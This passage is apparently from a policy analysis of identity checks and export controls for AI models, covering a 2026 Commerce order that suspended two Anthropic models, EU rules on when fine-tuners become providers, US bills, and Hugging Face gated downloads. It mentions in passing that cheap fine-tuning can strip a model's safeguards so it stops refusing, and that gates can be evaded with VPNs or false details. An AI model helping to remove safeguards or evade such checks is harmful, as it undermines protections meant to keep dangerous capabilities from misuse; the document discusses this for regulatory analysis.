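Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it turned both models off for everyone. Checking each account holder's passport would not have been enough, because many customers build the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned those customers that a foreign employee's or contractor's access to a model through an internal tool could also count as a deemed export. To obey the order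 and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn the nationality of its customers' staff and of anyone using the customers' public apps that included the models. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

Some websites reported that Fable 5 had returned around June 18 with identity checks and nationality restrictions. Nobody substantiated the story, and Tech Jacks Solutions, which had published it, retracted it four days later in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026).

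The list of permitted users did change. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

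This second version was far easier to carry out because Anthropic had to know only whether an account belonged to a listed organization, and no longer needed to know its users' nationalities. The government had in effect done the vetting itself by providing the list. That works for a hundred power companies and agencies, but hardly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew all of the June 12 controls, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Although the original order had required sorting people by citizenship, Anthropic announced no nationality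 check when Fable 5 returned. Its terms have, however, covered identity verification since July.

The government may well use the same method again. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

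### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The order was lawful only if the EAR covered the model, using the model counted as an export or release, and the department had the power to restrict that export for every foreigner at once. Critics have disputed all three points.

The letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers this new, since the department's earlier attempt at a control covered weights. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify one. The department could have avoided some of this trouble by naming the weights, which Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the cleanest fit for export law. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on them would have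 affected the company's foreign employees but no ordinary users, and might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order therefore depended on treating use of a model as a release of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A user sends text and gets text back without ever seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

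The bureau's letters on cloud computing also count against the order. After the 2009 letter, the bureau wrote one in 2011 about foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, the bureau concluded that their work does not release the customers' files to them, though other controlled technology they see may still need a license. A company later asked about an online store whose customers run programs on its servers without downloading them. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that "there is no export of software", although there might be an export of technology. According to Mayer Brown, the industry has relied widely on these letters, and they are still on the bureau's website.

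The letters aren't a complete answer, because each applies only to the facts one company described, and none of those companies was offering a model that could find and exploit software flaws. The distinction they draw is also somewhat artificial. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed of the 2014 letter that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were installed at home. If export controls are meant to keep a capability from an adversary, it hardly matters whose computer does the work. That is a good reason to change the rule, but a much weaker reason to think the existing rule already covers remote use.

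The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the department will argue from distillation. If a rival can train a copy of a model from enough of its answers, then giving access amounts to releasing the model. The essay replies that people can also work backward from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison seems sound for an ordinary user who asks a few dozen questions a week, but weaker for a network of accounts that sends millions. Even so, a concern about bulk copying would justify a rule about bulk use, and the June order covered even one question from one Canadian.

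Rozenshtein raises a narrower theory, that an individual answer can be controlled technology. An article in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write missile guidance code, and one in Lawfare points to proprietary information on producing the Nipah virus. A provider that sends such an answer to a foreign person has clearly revealed something. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and as Harvard Law Review notes, the June letter did not mention answers. It would also give providers little reason to check nationality, because few would want to tell Americans how to produce a dangerous virus either, and blocking the answer for everyone would be simpler.

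One of the two provisions cited in the letter covers military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide order. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That fits a worldwide order better, but it still applies only if there is an export. Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But according to the Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred the president from using it to control "informational materials".

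The critics have the better case about ordinary prompts, based on the wording of the regulations. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons, two from each party, had introduced the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) a month earlier. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law doesn't cover remote use. This is fair evidence but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

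The House bill went to the Senate banking committee, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists its last action as January 13, 2026. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it since, and the bill faces the same January deadline as the two distillation bills. If Congress passed it, the department could write rules requiring providers of the most capable hosted models to find out which of their users are foreign.

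A court might have settled the matter sooner. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's arguments that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order goes beyond the export statute. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are informational materials.

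A week after Legion sued, the government withdrew the controls, which gave the company most of what it wanted. No court appears to have ruled on the order's legality since. The government could reasonably say there is nothing left to decide, and Legion could cite Kessler's testimony as a sign that the government may impose similar controls again.

### Why published weights fall outside the rules

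Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to the public is enough. Neither a laboratory that posts a model's weights this way nor anyone who passes them on needs to know who receives them.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have been able to rely on this exclusion because so many people could use Fable 5. That seems doubtful, since the public could get answers from the model but nobody outside the company could obtain the model itself or pass it on.

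For an open-weight model, however, the exclusion would probably have made the order ineffective. The provision on military intelligence applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published weights aren't. The department could send the same letter to a laboratory about to publish its weights, but once they were public it would have nothing left to license. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, as Lawfare reported. The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August 2026 also leaves out open-weight models, according to Park (2026).

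Because of the condition about further dissemination, a laboratory that releases weights only to people it has approved, or forbids them to share the files, has arguably not published the weights, which makes them subject to the EAR. A cautious laboratory that starts checking identities could therefore take on export duties that a less careful one avoids. The burden would be light as long as the weights needed no license for most countries, but it would grow if the government began to control weights strictly.

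The department can also make exceptions to the exclusion. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame also remain subject to the EAR, even when they are freely available online. The department could in principle add a similar exception for the weights of very capable models.

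The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its only control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule added item 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It excluded models with published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. Fine-tuning counted toward the 10²⁶, but collecting and preparing the training data did not, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*.

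The control also loosened automatically as open models improved. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that it excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations. If someone published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a private model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled. There is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a stronger one, but the rule meant that a single publisher anywhere could raise the threshold for everyone. The bureau believed that no existing model had crossed the original threshold.

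A company that sends weights abroad today doesn't need a license because of this control, whether or not its text is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Harvard Law Review says that the Trump administration rescinded the control in May 2025, while Mayer Brown says that the administration has a policy of not enforcing it. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the bureau announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and has not enforced it since, but by mid-2026 it had not removed the text from the Code. It planned to do so by the end of September.

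### Private versions of published models

A company might fine-tune a published open-weight model on its own engineering records and keep the result private. The new weights differ from the published ones and have never been available to the public, so on a plain reading of the exclusion they are not published, and they become subject to the EAR like any other unpublished technology.

An item can be subject to the regulations without needing a license for most destinations, and because the 2025 control is not in use, no entry on the control list specifically covers model weights. The company could therefore send its version to a branch in Germany without a license. It would need one to send the file to an embargoed country or a blacklisted recipient, so it would have to know where the file was going and who would receive it. Exporters of ordinary goods already make these modest customer checks,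 which rarely depend on anyone's nationality.

The way the company stores its changes might also matter. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and put everything new in a small separate file, called an adapter. The company could then point its German branch to the public copy of the base model and send only the adapter. Other methods change all the weights a little, so the published and private parts can no longer be separated, although a lawyer might still argue that most of the information in the file is public. If the company only quantized the published model, which means rounding its weights, it would have added almost nothing of its own, and it would be strange to treat the result as a secret.

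The 2025 control explicitly addressed private models built on published ones, and it is still the most careful treatment of the question in US export law. According to WilmerHale, such a model stayed off the list if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example takes less than one two-millionth of 10²⁵ operations. Practically every hospital, bank or hobbyist could have kept a private version and sent it anywhere, subject to the ordinary embargoes. The control would have covered only companies that retrained an open model on an enormous scale.

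Derivatives of closed models were treated more strictly. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that fine-tuning or quantizing a controlled model made abroad did not free it from the control. The drafters evidently saw that a rule about weights would be ineffective if someone could escape it by changing them slightly. They considered where a derivative came from and how much new training had gone into it, which is a sensible approach for any rule that covers fine-tuning.

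### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

If the government tried to require a license for publishing weights, it would face a line of cases about computer code and free speech. The cases began with encryption, which the United States once controlled as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel expressly did not rule on object code. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, which never took place because the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is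 influential but not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit sided with a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas, and sent the case back to the lower court. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

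People have since tried to extend these arguments to digital files for making guns. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed one such challenge without prejudice, so the company could file it again.

The arguments that won in *Bernstein* and *Junger* apply poorly to model weights. A programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading its source code, but nobody learns much by reading 70 billion numbers. Researchers do study weights with special tools and publish their findings, so weights have some value for communication among experts. But most people download weights to run them, and a court that followed *Corley* could uphold a rule directed at what a model does. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's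 algorithms but not its weights, though they classify government limits on open release or API access as a form of prior restraint.

A duty to identify downloaders would raise a somewhat different issue from a license to publish. The laboratory could still release its model without official permission, but it would not reach people who won't give their names, and the government would have to justify that burden. None of the code cases decided how heavy such a burden may be.

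## When a fine-tuner becomes a supplier with duties of its own

A developer who downloads a laboratory's model, fine-tunes it on medical notes and uploads the result is the laboratory's customer but also acts much like a supplier. If the law required model suppliers to identify their customers, the developer might have to show identification to get the original model and then request it from everyone who wanted the new version. The second duty would depend on whether the new version counted as a separate model with its own supplier.

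Lawmakers and researchers have come up with four main tests, under which a fine-tuner could become responsible for a model by changing its weights at all, using more than a set amount of computing power, changing what the model can do, or releasing it under a new name. They wrote these tests mainly for rules about documentation, safety and liability, and none of the laws and drafts that use them would make a fine-tuner check who downloads a derivative. A future identity rule could borrow their definitions, and the choice of test would matter a great deal because so many models may be derivatives. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of other models.

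### Any change to the weights

The broadest test is in a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) counts anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights" of an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. It sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning, so training on ten examples would be enough. Someone who fine-tunes a model on someone else's servers would also count, because the definition covers people who direct the training as well as those who carry it out.

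Ball's broad definition is workable because he gives duties to very few of the people it covers. A developer must publish a document on how its model should behave if the model is a language model designed mainly for children, or if the developer has at least 25 million monthly users and minors may foreseeably use its products. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on advanced AI research over three years must publish a safety framework. A two-person company that fine-tunes a small open-weight model to tell children bedtime stories would have to publish the document on model behavior, while the medical-notes developer would not have to publish anything.

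The draft does not require anyone to identify customers. Its closest provision requires developers who publish the behavior document to describe how they keep out users who are not in the intended age groups. If a KYC law used Ball's definition without his limits, almost everyone who has ever uploaded a fine-tuned model would become a supplier that must check its customers.

### One third of the original training

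Only the European Union's test is now in use. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fine-tuning can produce a new model under the Act, but the Act does not specify when it does.

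The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indication of such a change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

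The guidelines use the same rule of thumb as the earlier example of hosted fine-tuning, about six operations for each parameter and each token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is about 9.8 × 10²³. If the developer fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of medical notes, which is several thousand books' worth of text, the job takes

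6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is less than 1/2,000 of the threshold. The number of parameters cancels out of the two calculations, so the test depends on whether the fine-tuner used a third as much text as the original developer, which in this case is about 2.3 trillion tokens. On eight Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the medical fine-tune would take about 30 hours, while reaching the threshold would take nearly eight years.

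Hospitals, start-ups and hobbyists therefore almost never take on a provider's duties by fine-tuning a model. The European Commission intended this. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say few modifications may currently meet the test.

If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original belongs to the most advanced class. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this fallback is about thirty times lower than the true one-third figure, but the medical fine-tune would still use only about an eightieth of it. A fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original was in the most advanced class, the fine-tuner must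 also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for that class.

The guidelines allow a provider to identify the people who download a model but do not require it. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license is exempt from some documentation duties, and the European Commission accepts that such a provider may verify users for security, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The provider must not make money from the personal data it collects.

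Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the documentation up to date after a modification below the threshold. The firm thinks the duty implicitly stays with the original provider. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they have done, so Orrick advises providers to require reports by contract. That is hardly practical for a provider that doesn't know who downloaded its model. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold, so a company that fine-tunes the same model every month would do well to keep a running total.

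### California's fixed number

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, used a fixed threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became a developer in their own right only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The medical fine-tune would have needed to be about 70,000 times larger.

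Any smaller amount of fine-tuning produced what the bill called a derivative, a category that also included exact copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to guard against catastrophic harm from derivatives as well as from the model it had trained. This closed the gap that Orrick found in the European approach, but it made the original developer responsible for what strangers did with its model, and developers of open-weight models objected strongly.

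SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to find out who a customer was, how they were paying and what they wanted the computers for before letting them use enough computing power to train a covered model. This resembles the federal cloud proposal of the same year. The requirement would have affected few fine-tuners, who rarely need so much power, and the bill did not require anyone to identify the people receiving a finished model.

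Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any test based on computing power, and it applies even more to fine-tuning than to original training.

### The FRONTIER Act and orders that follow a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, also starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

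It isn't clear what this means for someone who fine-tunes a very large model that another company published. Suppose training the original took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a small company adds a brief fine-tune. If the original training counts toward the total, the small company now has a model above the threshold. It would then have to publish a report before releasing the model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, since those duties apply to frontier developers of any size. But the bill defines a frontier developer as one that trained a model *using* that much computing power, and this company used hardly any. It seems more natural to read the bill as excluding the company, though it would be better to add a sentence to settle this.

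The bill would require large developers to identify themselves to the government, but they would have no KYC duty to identify their customers. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to register with the Commerce Department. If privately held, they would also have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, whereas banks use a threshold of 25 percent.

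The bill covers derivatives most fully in its section on emergencies. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend or restrict it. By default, the order would also cover every version made by fine-tuning, quantizing, pruning or merging the weights, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

An order that covers a model doesn't necessarily bind everyone who has a copy. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A hobbyist who had downloaded the weights months earlier and had no dealings with the developer could probably keep sharing a quantized version, even though the order's terms covered that version.

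An emergency order could indirectly require a developer to identify its customers, because the Secretary could limit use by "particular persons or categories of persons". The developer would then have to work out which customers the order covered, much as Anthropic would have had to do in June. The bill would also make this procedure, with its deadlines and hearings, the government's only way to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

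LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to House committees on July 23. Like the distillation bills, it has until early January to pass.

### Testing what changed

Computing power is a fairly good measure of how much work went into a modification, but a poor measure of whether the result is dangerous. Qi and colleagues, for example, removed a model's safeguards for 20 cents. Williams and colleagues draw on a survey by Davidson and others of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. If those figures are roughly right, a fine-tuner can make a model far more capable while staying well below the one-third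 line.

Measuring the change directly would avoid this problem. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the European Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe how a regulator might do this. An evaluator could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or give both the same questions and compare their answers one by one. The evaluator could instead use the amount of fine-tuning data or computing power, which is easier to measure, once experiments had shown how well those predict a change in behavior.

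Whether a fine-tuner becomes a supplier depends largely on how the regulator compares the modified model with the original. A model stripped of its safeguards may score the same as before in mathematics, coding and chemistry, because it has learned nothing new and has only stopped refusing requests. Comparing answers to dangerous requests would reveal the change. A model fine-tuned to reply in Welsh, however, would answer nearly everything differently without being any more dangerous.

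Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold, which they regard as a matter for policy and law. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A small developer could therefore learn only after fine-tuning a model that it had become a regulated supplier. With a compute threshold, the developer can make a rough estimate before starting. The European Commission chose computing power largely because it is easy to estimate, while admitting that it is an imperfect proxy.

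In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier would test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, an investigator can later ask both models the same question to see whether a harmful answer came from the original or the modification. This seems the soundest of the technical tests, although it requires more skill than many fine-tuners have.

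Hacker and Holweg also want liability law to use the same threshold. Under their proposal, anyone who changed a model enough to become its provider under the AI Act would also become its manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules, and could have to pay for harm caused by defects.

### A new name on the file

In the EU, a company that sells another firm's toaster under its own brand generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. Orrick suggests that, similarly, a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold could still become the provider by releasing the model under its own name or trademark. That reading is doubtful, because the guidelines make a modifier a provider "only if" the model has changed significantly, and the Act's definition covers people who develop a model or have one developed, not people who only relabel it. Orrick advises licensors to address the point in their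 contracts.

A test based on a model's name is easier to apply than one that needs calculations or experiments, because anyone can see the name. But the fine-tuner chooses the name, and one who wanted to avoid a supplier's duties could keep the original and add a version number. The AI Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a quantized medical model for free may fall outside it, whatever she calls the file.

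### Five awkward derivatives

The tests disagree most about things that are not ordinary fine-tunes.

| What someone passes on | Has it changed the weights? | Does it pass the one-third test? | Has it changed what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adapter file without the base model | Yes, once someone loads it | Almost never | Depends on the training examples |
| A merge of two models | Yes | Unclear | Often |
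| A compressed copy | Yes | No | Slightly, usually for the worse |
| A distilled model | No, it has weights of its own | The test doesn't fit | It usually does less than the original |
| A software wrapper | No | No | The product can do more, though the model is the same |

An adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model may take up a few hundred megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model itself. Under Ball's draft, the adapter's maker is a developer, because training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning. Under the European test, the maker almost certainly isn't a provider. The adapter could matter more than the base model for identity checks. If an adapter removes safeguards, checking everyone who downloads the base model would mostly collect the names of harmless people, and would miss anyone who got the model before the checks began.

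Averaging the weights of two models takes very little time on an ordinary computer, but the guidelines count the training that went into both when estimating the merged model's total. Two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class. On a literal reading, someone could create such a model on a laptop in an afternoon. Most merges combine fine-tunes of the same base model, and it would make sense to count the shared training only once, but the guidelines don't address this. They also don't specify whether the second model's training counts as computing power "used for the modification", which determines who the provider is.

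Quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, alters almost every number in the file but hardly changes the model's behavior. The European Commission treats a quantized version as the same model when the original provider makes it. Anyone else who quantizes the model stays below the threshold because they do no substantial training. Under Ball's wording, the answer depends on whether rounding the weights "substantially modifies" them, and a court could decide either way. A capability test would exempt the copy, even though many more people could run it at home.

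A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so it isn't a derivative in the sense used here, though Hacker and Holweg place distillation at the far end of their scale of customization. The Commission's method excludes the computing power used to train the original model, but it can count the power used to generate private training text. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 100 billion tokens to train a new 7-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 1.4 × 10²² operations, and training the new model takes about 4 × 10²¹. The total is well under 10²³, the level at which the Commission ordinarily treats a language model as general-purpose, so the new model's maker would probably have no provider duties. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a model only if its maker developed it after the original came under an emergency order.

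A company that builds a wrapper, for example by adding instructions, search and a medical interface to an unchanged model, has not made a new model under any of the weight-based tests. EU law treats it as the provider of an AI *system*, the finished product built around a model. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), moving a system from a harmless use to a high-risk one can bring new duties, though the Act's main high-risk rules do not yet apply. Williams and colleagues count wrapper-makers as downstream developers because added software can make a model considerably more useful, including to criminals.

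The tests based on weights, computing power and capability have limits when borrowed for KYC. They place no duties on someone who re-uploads a laboratory's model unchanged, yet the people who download that copy get everything the laboratory released. Asking whether a model is new makes sense when deciding who should document it, because only the person who changed it can describe the changes. An identity duty concerns who receives a capability, so it would make more sense to apply it to anyone who hands over the weights, changed or not. That would also cover a student who gives a friend a model on a memory stick, so the duty would need some other limit, such as the number of recipients or how dangerous the model is.

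### Regulating the fine-tuner or the laboratory

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ask whether the law should regulate downstream developers directly, make the original developers deal with the risk, or add no new rules.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against the person who made a model dangerous. Honest fine-tuners would also know their legal duties, and a simple registration requirement would let the authority see who is modifying models and how. The main objection is that fine-tuners are numerous and varied. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A small firm might give up or ignore the rules, and the authority would struggle to find the firms that ignored them. Some fine-tuners also weaken a model's safeguards without knowing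 it.

Rules for the original developers would apply to far fewer companies, and richer ones. Williams and colleagues list KYC screening among the possible measures, along with monitoring, limits on fine-tuning, and safety assessments that leave a margin for later improvements. Many laboratories already do some of this, but Williams and colleagues add that many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models. Such rules would give the authority no direct power over a harmful fine-tuner, and a laboratory forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Laboratories might also ban modifications outright, or keep records of customers' conversations for long periods to protect themselves.

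Without new rules, victims could still sue a careless fine-tuner, and governments could publish voluntary advice. This costs little, but a victim may find it very hard to prove that a particular modification caused the harm. The case for regulation faces the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of a downstream developer causing concrete harm, perhaps because reports of misuse seldom record whether someone had modified the model.

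They recommend voluntary guidance now, rules requiring original developers to plan for modifications, and close monitoring to see whether direct regulation is needed. If it is, they would start with models that are already regulated. A fine-tuner would have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or if it had another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. It would then have to register with an authority, describe the changes and their purpose, and show that the risk remained acceptable.

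This test identifies the right people better than a compute threshold does. It covers someone who removes a powerful model's safeguards for a few cents, but exempts a company that trains the same model to use Welsh. Its weakness is that it depends on what the fine-tuner knew, and a person who uploads a deliberately dangerous model under a false name will not register. The duty would give the authority grounds to punish that person once it had identified them by other means. As with registration under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn who supplied a model, but the supplier would not have to find out who received it.

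## Gated downloads and the copies made afterwards

Some developers already ask who is downloading their open-weight models. On Hugging Face, they can put a gate in front of a model's files, which is about as close as most open-weight releases come to a KYC check. Gates are optional, and they verify much less than a bank's check does, mainly because applicants rarely have to prove what they enter.

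### What happens at the gate

Hugging Face's guide *Gated models* explains how access requests work. Once a developer turns them on, anyone who wants the model's files must log in to a Hugging Face account, open the model's page in a browser and click a button that shares their username and email address with the developer. The developer can also ask for other details, such as the applicant's company, country or purpose.

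By default, Hugging Face approves every access request immediately. If the developer chooses manual approval, requests wait until the developer accepts or rejects them, and a rejected user can't ask again. A developer can also vet people elsewhere and use a script to admit them on Hugging Face. When Meta first released Llama 2, in 2023, users had to apply on a Meta website.

The developer gets a list of every applicant's username, display name and email address, along with the time and outcome of each request. The guide describes no step for checking names against documents or confirming that applicants work where they say they do. A developer who approves requests manually can check these things, but without the site's help. The site estimates each visitor's location from their IP address so that a developer can turn away people in the European Union, but a visitor could get around this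 by using a virtual private network, which would make them appear to be somewhere else.

Developers can withdraw a user's access to a gated download page at any time without notice. The user then can't download the model again or get later versions from that page, but the files already on their computer still work.

### A click, a form and a certificate

The simplest gate needs one click. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus 1.5, a family of open models, in July 2026. On the download page for the 8B model, users click "Agree" to accept the Apache 2.0 license and a separate acceptable use policy, and to share their username and email address (Swiss AI Initiative, *Apertus v1.5 8B*). *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records this agreement and lets the team send updates to people who deploy the model.

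The updates matter because the team responds to requests to delete personal data partly by releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it urges users to replace their copies every six months. An email address is enough to tell users about updates, even if the name they gave is false. Anyone unwilling to give an address can still use the smaller model in a hosted chat with no login, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

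Meta's Hugging Face form for Llama 4, a model released in April 2025, required applicants' full legal name, date of birth, country and employer. Banks collect similar details, but they have to verify them. Meta rejects some applicants. In a forum thread titled *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, an applicant complains of a refusal "without any explanation". In another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone replied that Meta's employees make these decisions and Hugging Face generally stays out of them. Meta had refused the person who started that thread access on Hugging Face, even though they had already obtained the model from Meta's own site.

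A form like this mostly blocks people who answer it honestly. One applicant, posting as hallowheart, asked Meta in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* to reconsider its refusal to share SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The post gives the applicant's affiliation as the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2020. That may be why Meta refused, though the post gives no reason. Someone at the same university who entered a different university's name might have got the files.

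Requiring documents would make lying harder. Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, a demonstration page with no model behind it, requires a certificate from CITI, a research ethics training program, and has a box for a link to the certificate. A reviewer who follows the link can compare the name on the certificate with the name on the form. The applicant could still be using a colleague's certificate, and the developer would need something like a passport and a live photograph to rule that out. Reviewing each certificate also takes staff time, which would be a serious expense for a model that thousands of people want. Access to prominent open-weight language models doesn't appear to require this much.

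### How much of the traffic passes through a gate

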